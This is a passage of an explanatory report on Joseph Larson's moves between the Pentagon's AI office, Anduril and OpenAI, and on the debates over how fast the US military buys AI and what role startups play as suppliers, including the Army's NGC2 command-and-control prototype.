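# Joseph Larson's Move to Anduril and Defense-Industry Views on Military AI

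## Larson's roles at the Pentagon, Anduril and OpenAI

Joseph P. Larson III is an American technology executive and Marine Corps Reserve colonel who ran the Pentagon's work on AI for combat from June 2022 until February 2024. He then became senior vice president and chief of staff at the weapons maker Anduril Industries, where he had worked before he entered the civil service. Since July 2025 he has headed the government business of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. His career is relevant to three disputes in American defense policy: how fast the armed forces should buy AI, what part startups should have in supplying it, and how much a weapon should be allowed to do without a human decision.

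### The CDAO, Project Maven and Anduril

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to spread the use of data and AI. *Organization V2*, a timeline on the CDAO's website, traces the office to four older bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer, and Advana, a data program that had belonged to the comptroller. The head of the CDAO at first reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but in 2025 the department moved the office under its research and engineering branch. Some analysts warned that the change could bury the office's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), while Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, said it was helping the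 CDAO move faster. Larson left before the change, when the head of the office still reported to the deputy secretary.

Project Maven began in 2017 and was the first Pentagon program to use AI at scale to find objects in drone video and other imagery. Its formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and it reported to the under secretary of defense for intelligence. The CDAO still runs a Maven Smart System. *Leadership*, the office's page of official biographies, lists a program director for the system.

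Anduril makes drones and other autonomous systems, along with Lattice, the software that directs them. According to Contrary Research, five people founded the company in 2017, including Brian Schimpf, its chief executive, and Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset. In August 2024 Anduril announced that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $14 billion, up from $8.5 billion in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that Trae Stephens, another founder, described the company as big for a startup but very small beside its competitors, meaning the five contractors that dominate the American arms business: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, General Dynamics, Raytheon (now RTX) and Northrop Grumman. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can Anduril Disrupt the US Defense Industry?* (2026), Marc Knez of the University of Chicago said that a large contractor's economics depend entirely on big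 contracts that repay its costs and add a fee.

### Early career and two periods at Maven

Larson graduated from the University of San Diego in 2001 and from Stanford Law School in 2009. He served as a reserve intelligence officer in the initial invasion of Iraq and with a counterterrorism task force, according to Stanford Law School's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III, United States Marine Corps Reserve*, a biography from his first years at Maven. He began his legal career at Sidley Austin, where he worked on antitrust and bankruptcy.

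The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest list of his later jobs. He was head of AI policy and strategy at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson* gives his title there as deployment strategist; he may have held both posts in turn. He then ran business operations at Tulco Labs, a private equity firm that tried to bring machine learning into heavily regulated industries. Anduril later made him senior director for three related fields: battle management; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and joint all-domain command and control, the department's effort to link sensors and weapons across all the services.

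Arkenstone Defense, whose board Larson joined in 2026, places the command-and-control work of that last job in his later period at Anduril. It almost certainly belongs to the earlier one, because the AI Conference's *Joe Larson*, a speaker's biography from 2023, lists the post of senior director among his past jobs, and he was still a Pentagon official that year. His move to Anduril in 2024 was therefore a return to a company that had employed him no later than 2021.

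Larson first came to Maven through the Marine Corps Reserve, serving on active duty as deputy chief. Vincent writes in *Joe Larson, Pentagon’s algorithmic warfare chief, resigning from CDAO*, an article for the news site DefenseScoop, that Larson helped found the project in 2016. The Potomac Officers Club and the AI Conference date his time as deputy chief from 2016 to 2019, but Maven started in 2017. Perhaps his posting to the under secretary's office began in 2016, while officials were still planning the project, and his biographers applied the name Maven to the whole posting. On either date, he was one of the project's earliest members.

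He returned to Maven in 2021 as a civilian, this time as its chief. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, employed him and lent him to the under secretary's office. This probably explains why MeriTalk, a government technology news site, places the Maven team at the agency while CSIS places it in the under secretary's office.

The dates of this second period are harder to establish. The CDAO's biography of Cameron Stanley, who now heads the office, lists him as chief of Maven from 2021 to 2022. The Potomac Officers Club's biography of Larson gives him the same job for the same years. A simple handover would not fit both biographies exactly, because if the first man stayed into 2022, the second could not have taken over in 2021. The two may have overlapped, with one serving as acting chief or both sharing the post, or one biography may count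 all of a man's time on the team as time leading it. Neither biography gives months, and the conflict remains unresolved.

### The Algorithmic Warfare Directorate

In June 2022 Larson became the first deputy chief digital and AI officer for algorithmic warfare, a post in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service. He led the Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, the part of the CDAO that applied AI to combat problems. In October 2023 the Defense Department confirmed that he would resign effective February 1, 2024. It had not found a successor, and its spokesperson gave Vincent no further details about his plans.

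In its statement on Larson's departure, the department credited him with three achievements "within the CDAO's first year": Alpha-1, Task Force Lima and Project Harbinger. Farewell statements are usually generous, and officials' earlier and later comments on the three programs give a more exact idea of what he did.

Alpha-1 is a set of shared services for teams that build AI, which the department calls "scaffolding". Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the directorate's division for that work, described it at a CSIS event in March 2024 as a portfolio, not a platform. Its first service was data labeling, the marking of examples from which a model learns to recognize, say, a ship in a photograph. According to MeriTalk's report of the event, Lugo called this a huge gap across the department. The more mature program offices had already hired labeling services, but the government did not always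 own the labeled data or have the right to share it. With a common service, a program office could leave the labeling to the CDAO and concentrate on building models and fitting them into weapon systems. Cooper (2024), in *CDAO’s Alpha-1 Portfolio Advances Pentagon’s AI Technology Development*, also lists testing and evaluation, and catalogs of models, as parts of the portfolio.

Larson's directorate launched Alpha-1, but the people who stayed did most of the delivery, so the department's praise needs qualifying. Lugo said that Alpha-1 first received money in the fiscal 2024 appropriations bill, and Congress did not fund the department for that year until March 2024, after Larson had left. Three programs were then moving onto the labeling service: the Marine Corps' Smart Sensor, the Coast Guard's work on detecting objects at sea, and the Navy's Harbinger. In April Cooper quoted Lugo as saying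 that Alpha-1 was "starting to get momentum".

Project Harbinger applies machine learning to underwater sound. The Navy wants the models for submarine crews and maritime patrol aircraft, among other users, and develops them in a cloud system cleared for secret data, according to HigherGov's *Project Harbinger*, a summary of a contracting notice. The U.S. Navy's *NWDC Guest Speaker Series* (2020) records that Captain John McGunnigle of the Undersea Warfighting Development Center took the lead on Harbinger in August 2018, when it was part of Project Maven. The department credited Larson's tenure with the development of advanced algorithms for detecting acoustic energy, but the project was already nearly four years old when he took over the directorate. Larson was deputy chief of Maven in 2018, so his connection with Harbinger may well go back further than the department's statement suggests.

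Task Force Lima, the newest of the three, was a group to assess generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request). The department created it in August 2023, fourteen months after Larson took up his post and so slightly after his "first year" had ended.

### Return to Anduril

Larson had returned to Anduril within ten weeks of leaving the Pentagon. Second Front's *Ep 48. Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), the page for an April 9 podcast episode, introduces him as senior vice president and chief of staff. The published biographies don't give his start date or describe his duties in that post.

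Anduril next chose Larson to lead a newly created National Security Operations team as senior vice president, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Anduril announces key promotions*, an undated repost of the company's announcement. He was to oversee "corporate partnerships & intelligence", customer success (helping existing buyers use what they have bought) and a Strategic Growth team. Intelligence Community News' *Anduril promotes key leaders* dates two other promotions in the same announcement, those of Christian Brose and Matthew Steckman, to January 23, 2025. It does not mention Larson, but his appointment very probably dates from the same day. He may have kept the title of chief of staff, since some later biographies use it, while others use only the newer title.

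The same announcement put Brose in charge of corporate strategy, government relations and communications, while Larson was responsible for partners, customers and growth. That division may be one reason so few public statements by Larson survive from his time at the company. It also means that other Anduril executives usually made the public arguments about procurement or autonomous weapons, and Larson did not necessarily agree with them.

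### OpenAI and the Arkenstone board

Larson joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Wash100, an annual award for people in government contracting. As vice president and head of government, he deals with local, state, federal and foreign governments. That month his old office, the CDAO, announced separate agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to speed the department's adoption of their most advanced models. DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) mentions the agreements and Larson's new job but reports no connection between them.

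Larson's employer, OpenAI, introduced ChatGPT Gov and OpenAI for Government in 2025, and it offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the whole federal executive branch at $1 per agency for a year. It also partnered with Leidos, a large government contractor, to bring AI tools into federal agencies. The award's organizers cite these ventures in honoring Larson, along with OpenAI's agreement with Amazon Web Services, worth about $38 billion, but they do not say what he did in each. OpenAI was the customer in the Amazon deal, buying computing power for its own models, so the deal is little evidence of his work with governments.

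In July 2026, Larson took on a second role while remaining at OpenAI. Arkenstone Defense, a California company, named him lead independent director of its board. Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director* dates the announcement to July 21. Arkenstone handles administrative work for technology companies selling to the federal government, including payroll, staff security clearances, contracting support and accreditation. More than two dozen defense technology companies used its services at the time.

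### His public statements

Records survive of two appearances Larson made while in office, both in 2023. In August he sat on a panel at Google Cloud Next, Google's conference for business customers, where he asked industry to help the department with generative AI and said the department needed to move fast to prepare for it. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima spurs movement in the DOD to understand generative AI* (2023), which describes the panel, is sponsored content, so it is reasonable evidence for the words it quotes but weaker evidence for how the discussion went. His talk at the AI Conference was an interview with Brian Raymond, the founder of the software company Unstructured. According to its title, the talk would cover lessons from the Pentagon's past work on machine learning and look at the next decade, but the conference page has no transcript.

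Larson's second period at Anduril lasted at most seventeen months, and his only known appearance from that time was in April 2024 on the podcast *All Quiet on the Second Front*. Second Front published a summary but no transcript. According to the summary, Larson discussed the changing character of war, the role of algorithmic warfare, the relation between fast-moving technology and policymaking, the use of AI in defense, and the strategic shifts that recent world events had made necessary. The host also says he stressed "agility and innovation". The summary does not give his position on any of these topics, and it would be a mistake to infer it from what his colleagues were saying.

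He has spoken more often for OpenAI. At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit on September 12, 2025, he said that individuals had already adopted AI and that the harder question was what institutional adoption looks like. He argued that a government body needed both access to a model and a partnership that covered infrastructure, data and, above all, security, particularly once AI agents begin to act inside its systems. A statement on the Leidos partnership makes a similar point about trust and security.

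Larson's longest recorded remarks come from a keynote at a contractors' summit, which Wash100 dates to February 26, 2026. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive* reports that he told the audience many officials are excited about AI but lack the computing capacity, or even the electric power, for their plans. He said that many of the requests he received from public servants were for tasks ChatGPT could already do in 2022, such as drafting emails and summarizing reports, and that the gap between what AI can do and how people use it was growing. He advised agencies to budget heavily for trust and safety as well as for the application itself, criticized federal buying practices as outdated, and called for regular feedback between agencies and the laboratories that build the models. The advice may be sound, but it came from an executive whose company would gain from closer ties between agencies and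 those laboratories.

In his most recent statement, a few sentences in Arkenstone Defense's July 2026 announcement, Larson says that commercial companies will build the next generation of defense technology and that too many of them underestimate what it takes to become a trusted supplier.

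## How fast the military should buy AI

In August 2023, while still in government, Larson told the Google Cloud Next panel that generative AI was a "technology that leaked from the laboratory" and that "the department needs to move fast" to prepare for it. According to DefenseScoop, he said Task Force Lima arose from concern about the "enormous risks" if people misapplied or misunderstood the technology, and from benefits that were still "unrealized and unproved". Of the goals he cited, DefenseScoop listed working out how to measure the performance of models first. He did not say that the department should finish measuring before it bought anything. He wanted it to prepare quickly, and he did not discuss contracts in the quoted remarks.

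The summary of Larson's podcast interview from his Anduril years includes no view on the military's buying rules, and his criticism of them dates from February 2026, when he was at OpenAI. Brose and Schimpf made a more detailed case for buying quickly, but they were speaking for Anduril, not for Larson.

### Why a purchase takes years

A conventional purchase goes through five stages, and much of the delay comes from doing them one after another. Other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most federal buying rules, speed up only some of these stages.

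| Stage | What happens | Effect of an other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Military staff write down what the system must do, often in great detail | Small, though officials can start from a broad problem instead of a full specification |
| Budget | The department plans its spending about two years ahead, and Congress must approve it | None |
| Competition | Officials invite bids, compare them and negotiate a contract | Large, because most of the usual rules do not apply |
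| Testing | Engineers and soldiers check that the system works, and security officials decide whether it may join military networks | None directly, though soldiers may try a prototype before the checks are complete |
| Production | Factories build the system, and units receive it and train on it | The department can often skip a second competition after a successful prototype, but manufacture and training take as long as before |

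Budgeting is the hardest stage to speed up. A program manager who finds a useful product after the budget has closed must wait for the next budget or take money from something else. When the Army wanted a new battlefield network, its budget reviewers looked elsewhere and identified $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026 that it could transfer to the project, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress.

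Congress requires the department to meet at least one of four conditions before using one of these agreements for a prototype. The easiest is to include a "nontraditional" contractor, a company that has gone at least a year without a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. For the network project, Anduril certified itself as nontraditional, while Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional contractor, qualified by having such a company on its team. The condition excludes few bidders, since even Lockheed can meet it this way.

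### The argument from Anduril's leaders

Brose and Schimpf argue that America's rivals field weapons faster, that technology goes out of date before a slow buyer receives it, and that existing law allows the department to buy faster. They conclude that the department should buy finished products in large numbers. This summary combines Brose's testimony to a House committee in December 2024, an interview with Schimpf in January 2025, and Brose's remarks on a panel at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025.

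Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, told the committee that China was outproducing American industry in warships, combat aircraft, missiles and drones, and that its shipbuilding capacity was more than two hundred times that of the United States. In George and Schimpf (2025), *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, an interview by a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril, Schimpf said that China ran hundreds of hypersonic weapons tests a year and the United States ran four. He expected the gap to compound because engineers learn something from every test.

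Brose's figures, however, measure how much China builds, and a country with enormous shipyards may still be slow to adopt software. Joe Felter of Stanford University, who sat on the Aspen panel with Brose, disputed that America had already fallen behind overall, though he said China had gotten ahead in some technologies and was closing in on almost all the others (Aspen Security Forum, *From Acquisition to Adoption*, 2025). That is a reason for urgency, but a weaker reason to accept extra risk in order to catch up.

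Schimpf said that a new missile takes about 12 years to go from concept to service and that the F-35 fighter took 25. Brose joked at Aspen that if he had bought his phone the Pentagon's way, with requirements written in 2007, he would now own the most amazing flip phone. Neither man mentioned the budget cycle, but a two-year wait for money would hurt most in AI, where developers replace their models within months. The missile timeline is a poor guide to software purchases because the Pentagon has had a separate procedure for software since 2020, built around small teams and frequent deliveries.

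Rapid aging is also an argument against buying in bulk, since an army that orders ten thousand units of this year's product will soon find them all outdated. Brose proposes designing products that engineers can keep changing, with software they can update and parts they can swap while the factory is running. This works well for software but less well for radios and computers that soldiers have already bolted into vehicles.

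Brose and Schimpf did not consistently hold that existing law lets the military buy quickly. At Aspen, Brose said the country already had flexible legal and ethical frameworks for bringing in untested technology and was not using them fast enough, but he was answering a question about oversight and meant testing and certification. On buying, he told the same audience that the Pentagon needed "an entirely alternative pathway", and Schimpf wanted action by Congress as well as the executive branch. Anduril's history is better evidence that the law allows fast buying. Brose credited the company's start in counter-drone work to a prototype contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

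Schimpf thought the main obstacle was people, because for everyone in the Pentagon who has to deliver something, ten others can say no. He wanted program offices to have full authority to field equipment and to answer to senior leaders for the risks. But he also said those ten were there because the Pentagon had added an office to check the work whenever something went wrong. Some of those offices may no longer be needed, but removing the others could bring back the failures that prompted them.

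Both men ultimately wanted large production contracts for products that companies had already developed. Schimpf estimated that between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the defense budget went to the kinds of systems Anduril makes, and he and Brose thought about 2 percent would be enough to transform the force. Brose told the committee that in war games the United States ran out of critical munitions in less than a week of fighting China, which is a serious argument for buying more weapons, at least cheap missiles and drones.

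Schimpf also said that cost-plus contracts, which repay a supplier's costs and add a fee, reward delay because profit rises the longer the work takes. He overstated this, since federal law forbids a fee that rises as a percentage of actual costs. But he is partly right, because the contractor still loses little by being late.

The problem with the conclusion is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a military product is "finished" until many soldiers have used it in bad conditions. Both executives also sell the products they want the department to order. Brose complained to the committee of "slow, onerous" testing, but the department also uses testing to find out what it has bought.

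### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) project shows what the military can achieve by buying quickly and what it can miss. NGC2 is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with a single pool of data that commanders can use on tablets and other devices. Its four layers are radios and satellite links, computing hardware, data, and applications. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The Army used an other transaction agreement, according to its *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025).

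Anduril said it had a working prototype in a field test eight weeks after the award. That was quick, but the company had a head start from earlier NGC2 experiments, and the Army had already tried the system with a battalion in March 2025. Zach Kramer, who heads Anduril's mission command office, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company would roll out what it had and keep improving it instead of waiting for a perfect system.

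On September 5, seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli of the Army's chief information office signed a memo that described the platform as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed to be assessed. These details come from BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story. The Army had rated the prototype's technical risk as low, but it was rating Anduril's ability to build the system, not the system's security against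 attack.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir, its main partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security flaws. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army also said it had mitigated several of the risks.

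These replies are reasonable about the faults themselves. A prototype is the right place to find them, and the Army found them early in an 11-month contract. But fixing individual flaws does not address Chiulli's other criticism, which concerned the way people were working. The memo describes what "seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process for doing it.

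The Army later changed the process too. By August 2026, its security teams were scanning new software continuously as suppliers added it, and every application had to pass code scans and a risk assessment before it entered the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said it would take "forever" to build the whole system and then take it apart for security checks. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in an application and quarantined it automatically. These accounts come from the officials responsible for NGC2, so they are weaker evidence than an outside assessment, but the changes they describe address Chiulli's complaint about process.

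The largest trial came in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for ten days. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that troops valued the live tracking of their own forces and some of the AI applications. But their hardware overheated and they had frequent connection faults. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. The Army announced that NGC2 was ready for more units, while Ellis called it "ready, but not done".

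By then Anduril already had the lead role. The Army had hired a Lockheed Martin team in September 2025 to build a rival prototype for the 25th Infantry Division, but in June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for both prototypes. Lockheed kept the job of adapting the system for the 25th Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In October Anduril received a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the system, starting with I Corps, the Army's headquarters for the Pacific. The maximum is 18 times the value of the prototype agreement, but the base period is worth only $162.8 million, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The base amount is the better guide to what the Army has committed so far.

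Fifteen months from a prototype award to a contract for wider use is fast by Pentagon standards. Equipping the whole Army will take much longer. Officials told the GAO that they hoped to give the full system to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but they had not scheduled which units would get it after 2027 or estimated its lifetime cost. The 4th Infantry Division's equipment alone cost more than $1 billion, over ten times the prototype agreement. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps headquarters and years of support, although lighter divisions should be cheaper.

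The timetable is tight as well. The Army plans to have equipped or started equipping four of the 15 formations by the end of fiscal 2027. Even if it finishes all four by then, 11 will remain for the next five years, and officials' cost projections allow for two a year. That would leave the Army one short in 2032.

### How far the department has come round

The department now agrees with much of what Brose and Schimpf said about contracts. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made the faster software procedure the preferred one for software in weapons programs. He also made other transaction agreements and open calls for commercial products the default methods for most purchases under that procedure. In a November 2025 strategy, the department went further and adopted speed of delivery as the organizing principle of its buying, with more flexible requirements. Congress helped by dropping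 a rule that products bought through the open calls had to be innovative, a change it made in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Larson complained about outdated buying practices three months after the strategy, though he was speaking of the federal government in general.

In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), a statement from the end of the desert trial, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says that the biggest risk to national defense is "not moving fast enough". Brose had told the Aspen audience almost the same thing a year earlier. But General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, said after the trial that the Army would reject equipment that did not perform as advertised.

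The department has made less progress on the stages that a contract cannot shorten. It asked for early and accurate cost estimates in its November strategy, but nine months later the Army still had no estimate for NGC2 as a whole. The Army has since accepted the GAO's advice to produce one, along with a full schedule. Some units are getting the system in pieces. In September 2026, III Armored Corps began receiving the communications and computing layers without the data and applications, as Lawrence reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026).

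Funding may now affect the pace more than contracting does. Published figures for the Army's fiscal 2027 request range from $904 million to about $4 billion. The larger figure is closer to the $3.3 billion the Army requested for all four layers in fiscal 2026, so the smaller one probably covers only part of the project. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, commander of I Corps, told reporters that he wanted the system across his formation by the end of fiscal 2027 but that the pace depended on "resources available". *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Congress was then in recess and the Senate had not yet passed the annual defense authorization act.

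## Startups as suppliers to the Pentagon

Larson has made requests of technology suppliers both as a buyer and from industry. At Google Cloud Next in August 2023, he said the Defense Department would need the "integrated insights of the technology community" on generative AI. According to DefenseScoop, he wanted advice on how the technology would affect the whole department, as well as on the companies' own products. That is a lot to ask of a seller, because a company knows its product better than anyone but has little reason to dwell on consequences that might put off the buyer.

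In July 2026, when he was at OpenAI, Larson said that new defense capability would come from commercial companies but that "too many still underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier". This time he wanted companies to learn how to work with the government. Intelligence Community News published the statement, which also promoted Arkenstone Defense, a company that sells help with this problem. Larson had just joined its board, and in his next sentence he credited it with solving the problem "at scale".

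Larson may still be right. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, made a similar point in Acquisition Talk's *The next generation of defense primes with Matt Steckman and Trae Stephens* (2023), a joint interview with Steckman, who was then Anduril's chief revenue officer. Stephens said that many small firms were building good technology but did not understand the system well enough to sell it. He too had an interest in saying so, since he was explaining why Anduril buys such firms. But he and Steckman mostly blamed the Pentagon for new suppliers' difficulties, a view Larson is not known to have expressed while at Anduril.

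### The valley of death

The valley of death is the gap between a successful prototype and a funded production contract, where many small suppliers fail, mainly because they run out of cash. A startup may win a small contract, build a prototype and impress the soldiers who try it, but the officials who want the product often have no money in the current budget to order it. The company must keep paying its engineers while it waits. In Acquisition Talk's *Leaping the valley of death with Matt Steckman*, an interview from Anduril's early years, Steckman pointed out that the company had not existed when the department planned that year's budget. Large contractors can survive the wait because they have other projects at later stages.

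Startups can find small Pentagon contracts more easily than large ones. In *Start Ups to the Rescue* (2024), an Aspen Security Forum panel transcript, Doug Beck, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, counted 267 organizations in the department that described themselves as working on innovation. Tara Murphy Dougherty, chief executive of the software company Govini, said the department was now open to startups but that the officials who write large contracts didn't understand their business. Her example was an Army plan to spend $1 billion on software over ten years, entirely through cost-plus contracts, which she said no venture-backed company could bid on. That was probably an overstatement, but a cost-plus contract requires an accounting system that satisfies government auditors, and it does little to repay money a company has already spent on development.

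Troy Demmer of Gecko Robotics, whose robots inspect ships and other infrastructure, told the same panel that a three-star admiral's support had not been enough. The Navy wanted his company's product, but the Navy's existing contracts did not suit a fixed price. Beck cited Anduril as a success. His unit had paid for the first sites of the company's counter-drone system, and Special Operations Command had then committed a billion dollars.

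Even a successful prototype can take years to reach production. On December 3, 2024, after leading a three-year prototype project, the CDAO announced a production agreement for software that shares data between military networks. Its announcement, *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024), does not name the supplier or the price. *CDAO awards Anduril $100M to scale Lattice-powered Edge Data Mesh* (Maher, 2024) identifies the supplier as Anduril and describes a three-year agreement for a fixed $100 million. GovConWire reports that the department committed about $33 million at the start and that work would run until November 2028, which is closer to four years. Larson had left the CDAO ten months before the award. The office's announcement doesn't mention him and is not evidence that he had any part in the agreement.

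### Who pays when costs overrun

Under a cost-plus contract, the department bears most of the risk. Anduril prefers to develop a product largely with its own money and then sell it at a set price. Steckman said the company aimed to get a product 50 to 80 percent complete before asking the government to join a project to finish it.

Suppose two companies each plan to spend $100 million developing and building the same batch of drones. One has a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $10 million. The other pays its own costs and offers the drones for $120 million. Both then spend 30 percent more than planned.

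| $ million | Cost-plus contract | Self-funded product at a set price |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cost | 100 | 100 |
| What the department expects to pay | 110 | 120 |
| Actual cost | 130 | 130 |
| What the department pays | 140 | 120 |
| Result for the company | Profit of 10 | Loss of 10 |

The department loses $30 million to the overrun in the cost-plus case and nothing in the set-price case. In effect, the higher set price includes $10 million of insurance. The self-funded company could also lose the whole $130 million if the department decides not to buy. The department isn't fully protected either, because a supplier that loses money on one order may charge more for the next or stop making the product, and the department then needs another supplier.

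Stephens said this risk justified a higher margin. He said Anduril was aiming for something like the 40 to 50 percent common among commercial hardware companies, so that it could pay for new products from its profits. In Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, a transcript of a 2024 panel, he put the five largest contractors' margins on cost-plus work at 7 to 12 percent.

His evidence for Anduril's own spending is weaker. He told Acquisition Talk that in 2021 the company had spent almost a quarter as much on research and development as the five largest contractors combined, and that it spent all its revenue on this work every year. These claims conflict, because Acquisition Talk puts Anduril's 2021 revenue at $150 million. The five would then have spent little more than $600 million combined, but Lockheed Martin alone reported about $1.5 billion. Anduril very probably did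 reinvest a much larger share of its revenue than they did, but its spending was not close to a quarter of theirs unless it also spent heavily from its investors' money.

The self-funded model also becomes harder to sustain as a company grows. When only one company can supply a major weapon, officials often negotiate the price from its current costs and allow a modest profit. Most of its earlier development spending does not count, so a 10 percent profit could leave Anduril with an overall loss. Asked in the earlier interview whether the company would ever accept a cost-plus contract, Steckman said, "Probably not. But maybe." By 2023 he was saying that Anduril had "no choice" but to accept the government's usual contract and accounting structures if it wanted to join the largest programs.

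### What Steckman and Stephens want changed

In the earlier interview, Steckman asked the department to hold new competitions for existing programs more often, give larger sums to new companies that win, and move money more freely within a budget year. In 2023 he added that officials should describe the result they want, test competing prototypes in the field, and choose quickly.

He also wanted them to compare prices instead of profit margins. A company that charges $100 million at a 50 percent margin should be able to beat one that charges $500 million at a 10 percent margin, he said. Both would make a $50 million profit, but the department would save $400 million by choosing the cheaper one. This is a good argument against judging a bid by its margin, but only if the two products work equally well, which is why he put so much weight on field tests.

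Stephens complained that the department was afraid to pick winners among new companies. He told the Statecraft panel that the department split its innovation money into thousands of "tiny little pots", none of which had a real chance of leading to production. He said that if the system worked properly, perhaps half of major weapons programs over the next ten years would go to technology companies new to the field.

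This is in some tension with Steckman's advice. Larger awards to fewer companies would help the winners cross the valley of death but leave fewer rivals for the next competition. Frequent competitions would keep those rivals interested, though a company might hesitate to build a factory for a contract it could soon lose. The department could do both by making large awards and reopening them at fixed dates. Moving money more freely would be harder to arrange, because Congress would have to give up some control over spending.

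### Anduril's success and the wider market

Stephens doubted that Anduril's success proved there was a market for many such companies. "What if it was just Anduril?" he asked the Statecraft audience, and said that investors would then lose a lot of money. He said that Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had backed thousands of companies and that twelve of them had produced more than 95 percent of its returns. Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, said in an interview published by a16z, an investor in Anduril, that there would not be 500 success stories. A warning that discourages investment in rivals suits Anduril, but it runs partly against Stephens's own interests because he also invests in other defense suppliers.

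Investors have not heeded the warning. Defense startups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). Anduril's $5 billion round in May was about a third of the 2026 total. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that in April, small AI companies were suddenly getting calls from generals after the department cut off the AI developer Anthropic. But production contracts are a better test of whether there is a market than calls or investments.

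The Air Force's drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets, are a stronger case. Stephens praised the service for choosing Anduril and General Atomics in 2024 over Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. In June 2026, both companies won contracts to build the first aircraft, while six others were to compete over the software that flies them (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). This shows that a newcomer can beat the largest contractors to a major program, but it is weaker evidence about startups in general, since General Atomics has been selling drones to the military for decades.

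Anduril is no longer small for a startup. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reports that its 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion and that the May round valued it at $61 billion. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reports that by October an offer to buy employees' shares valued the company at about $90 billion, and that it had announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. Lockheed was worth $130 billion in July, but its annual sales exceed $70 billion. Anduril's revenue is only about 3 percent of that, so its valuation reflects what investors expect it to become.

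Anduril has yet to prove that it can manufacture in quantity. Marc Knez told Chicago Booth Review that he thought it would probably succeed, but said it had not yet shown that it could build more cheaply. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a run of bad news about crashing drones and failing undersea vehicles. The company defended these failures as trial and error, and Schimpf accused established contractors of "fighting dirty". Trial and error is a fair defense while Anduril is paying for the trials, but it is less convincing once a military unit is waiting for the product.

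If Anduril becomes a dominant contractor, it will probably be in software first. The Pentagon could fairly easily replace one company's drone with another's, but replacing Anduril's Lattice software would be harder because other suppliers' equipment and applications connect through it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI models. Eight months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it was unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

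The CDAO tried to guard against this in its December 2024 agreement, which said that the government would own the data infrastructure and that other companies could connect to it through open interfaces. The department could therefore change suppliers, but it would still have to pay for the change and retrain its users. Holding new competitions often, as Steckman advised, would add useful protection, and Anduril now has more contracts that it could lose in them.

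### Officials who go to work for suppliers
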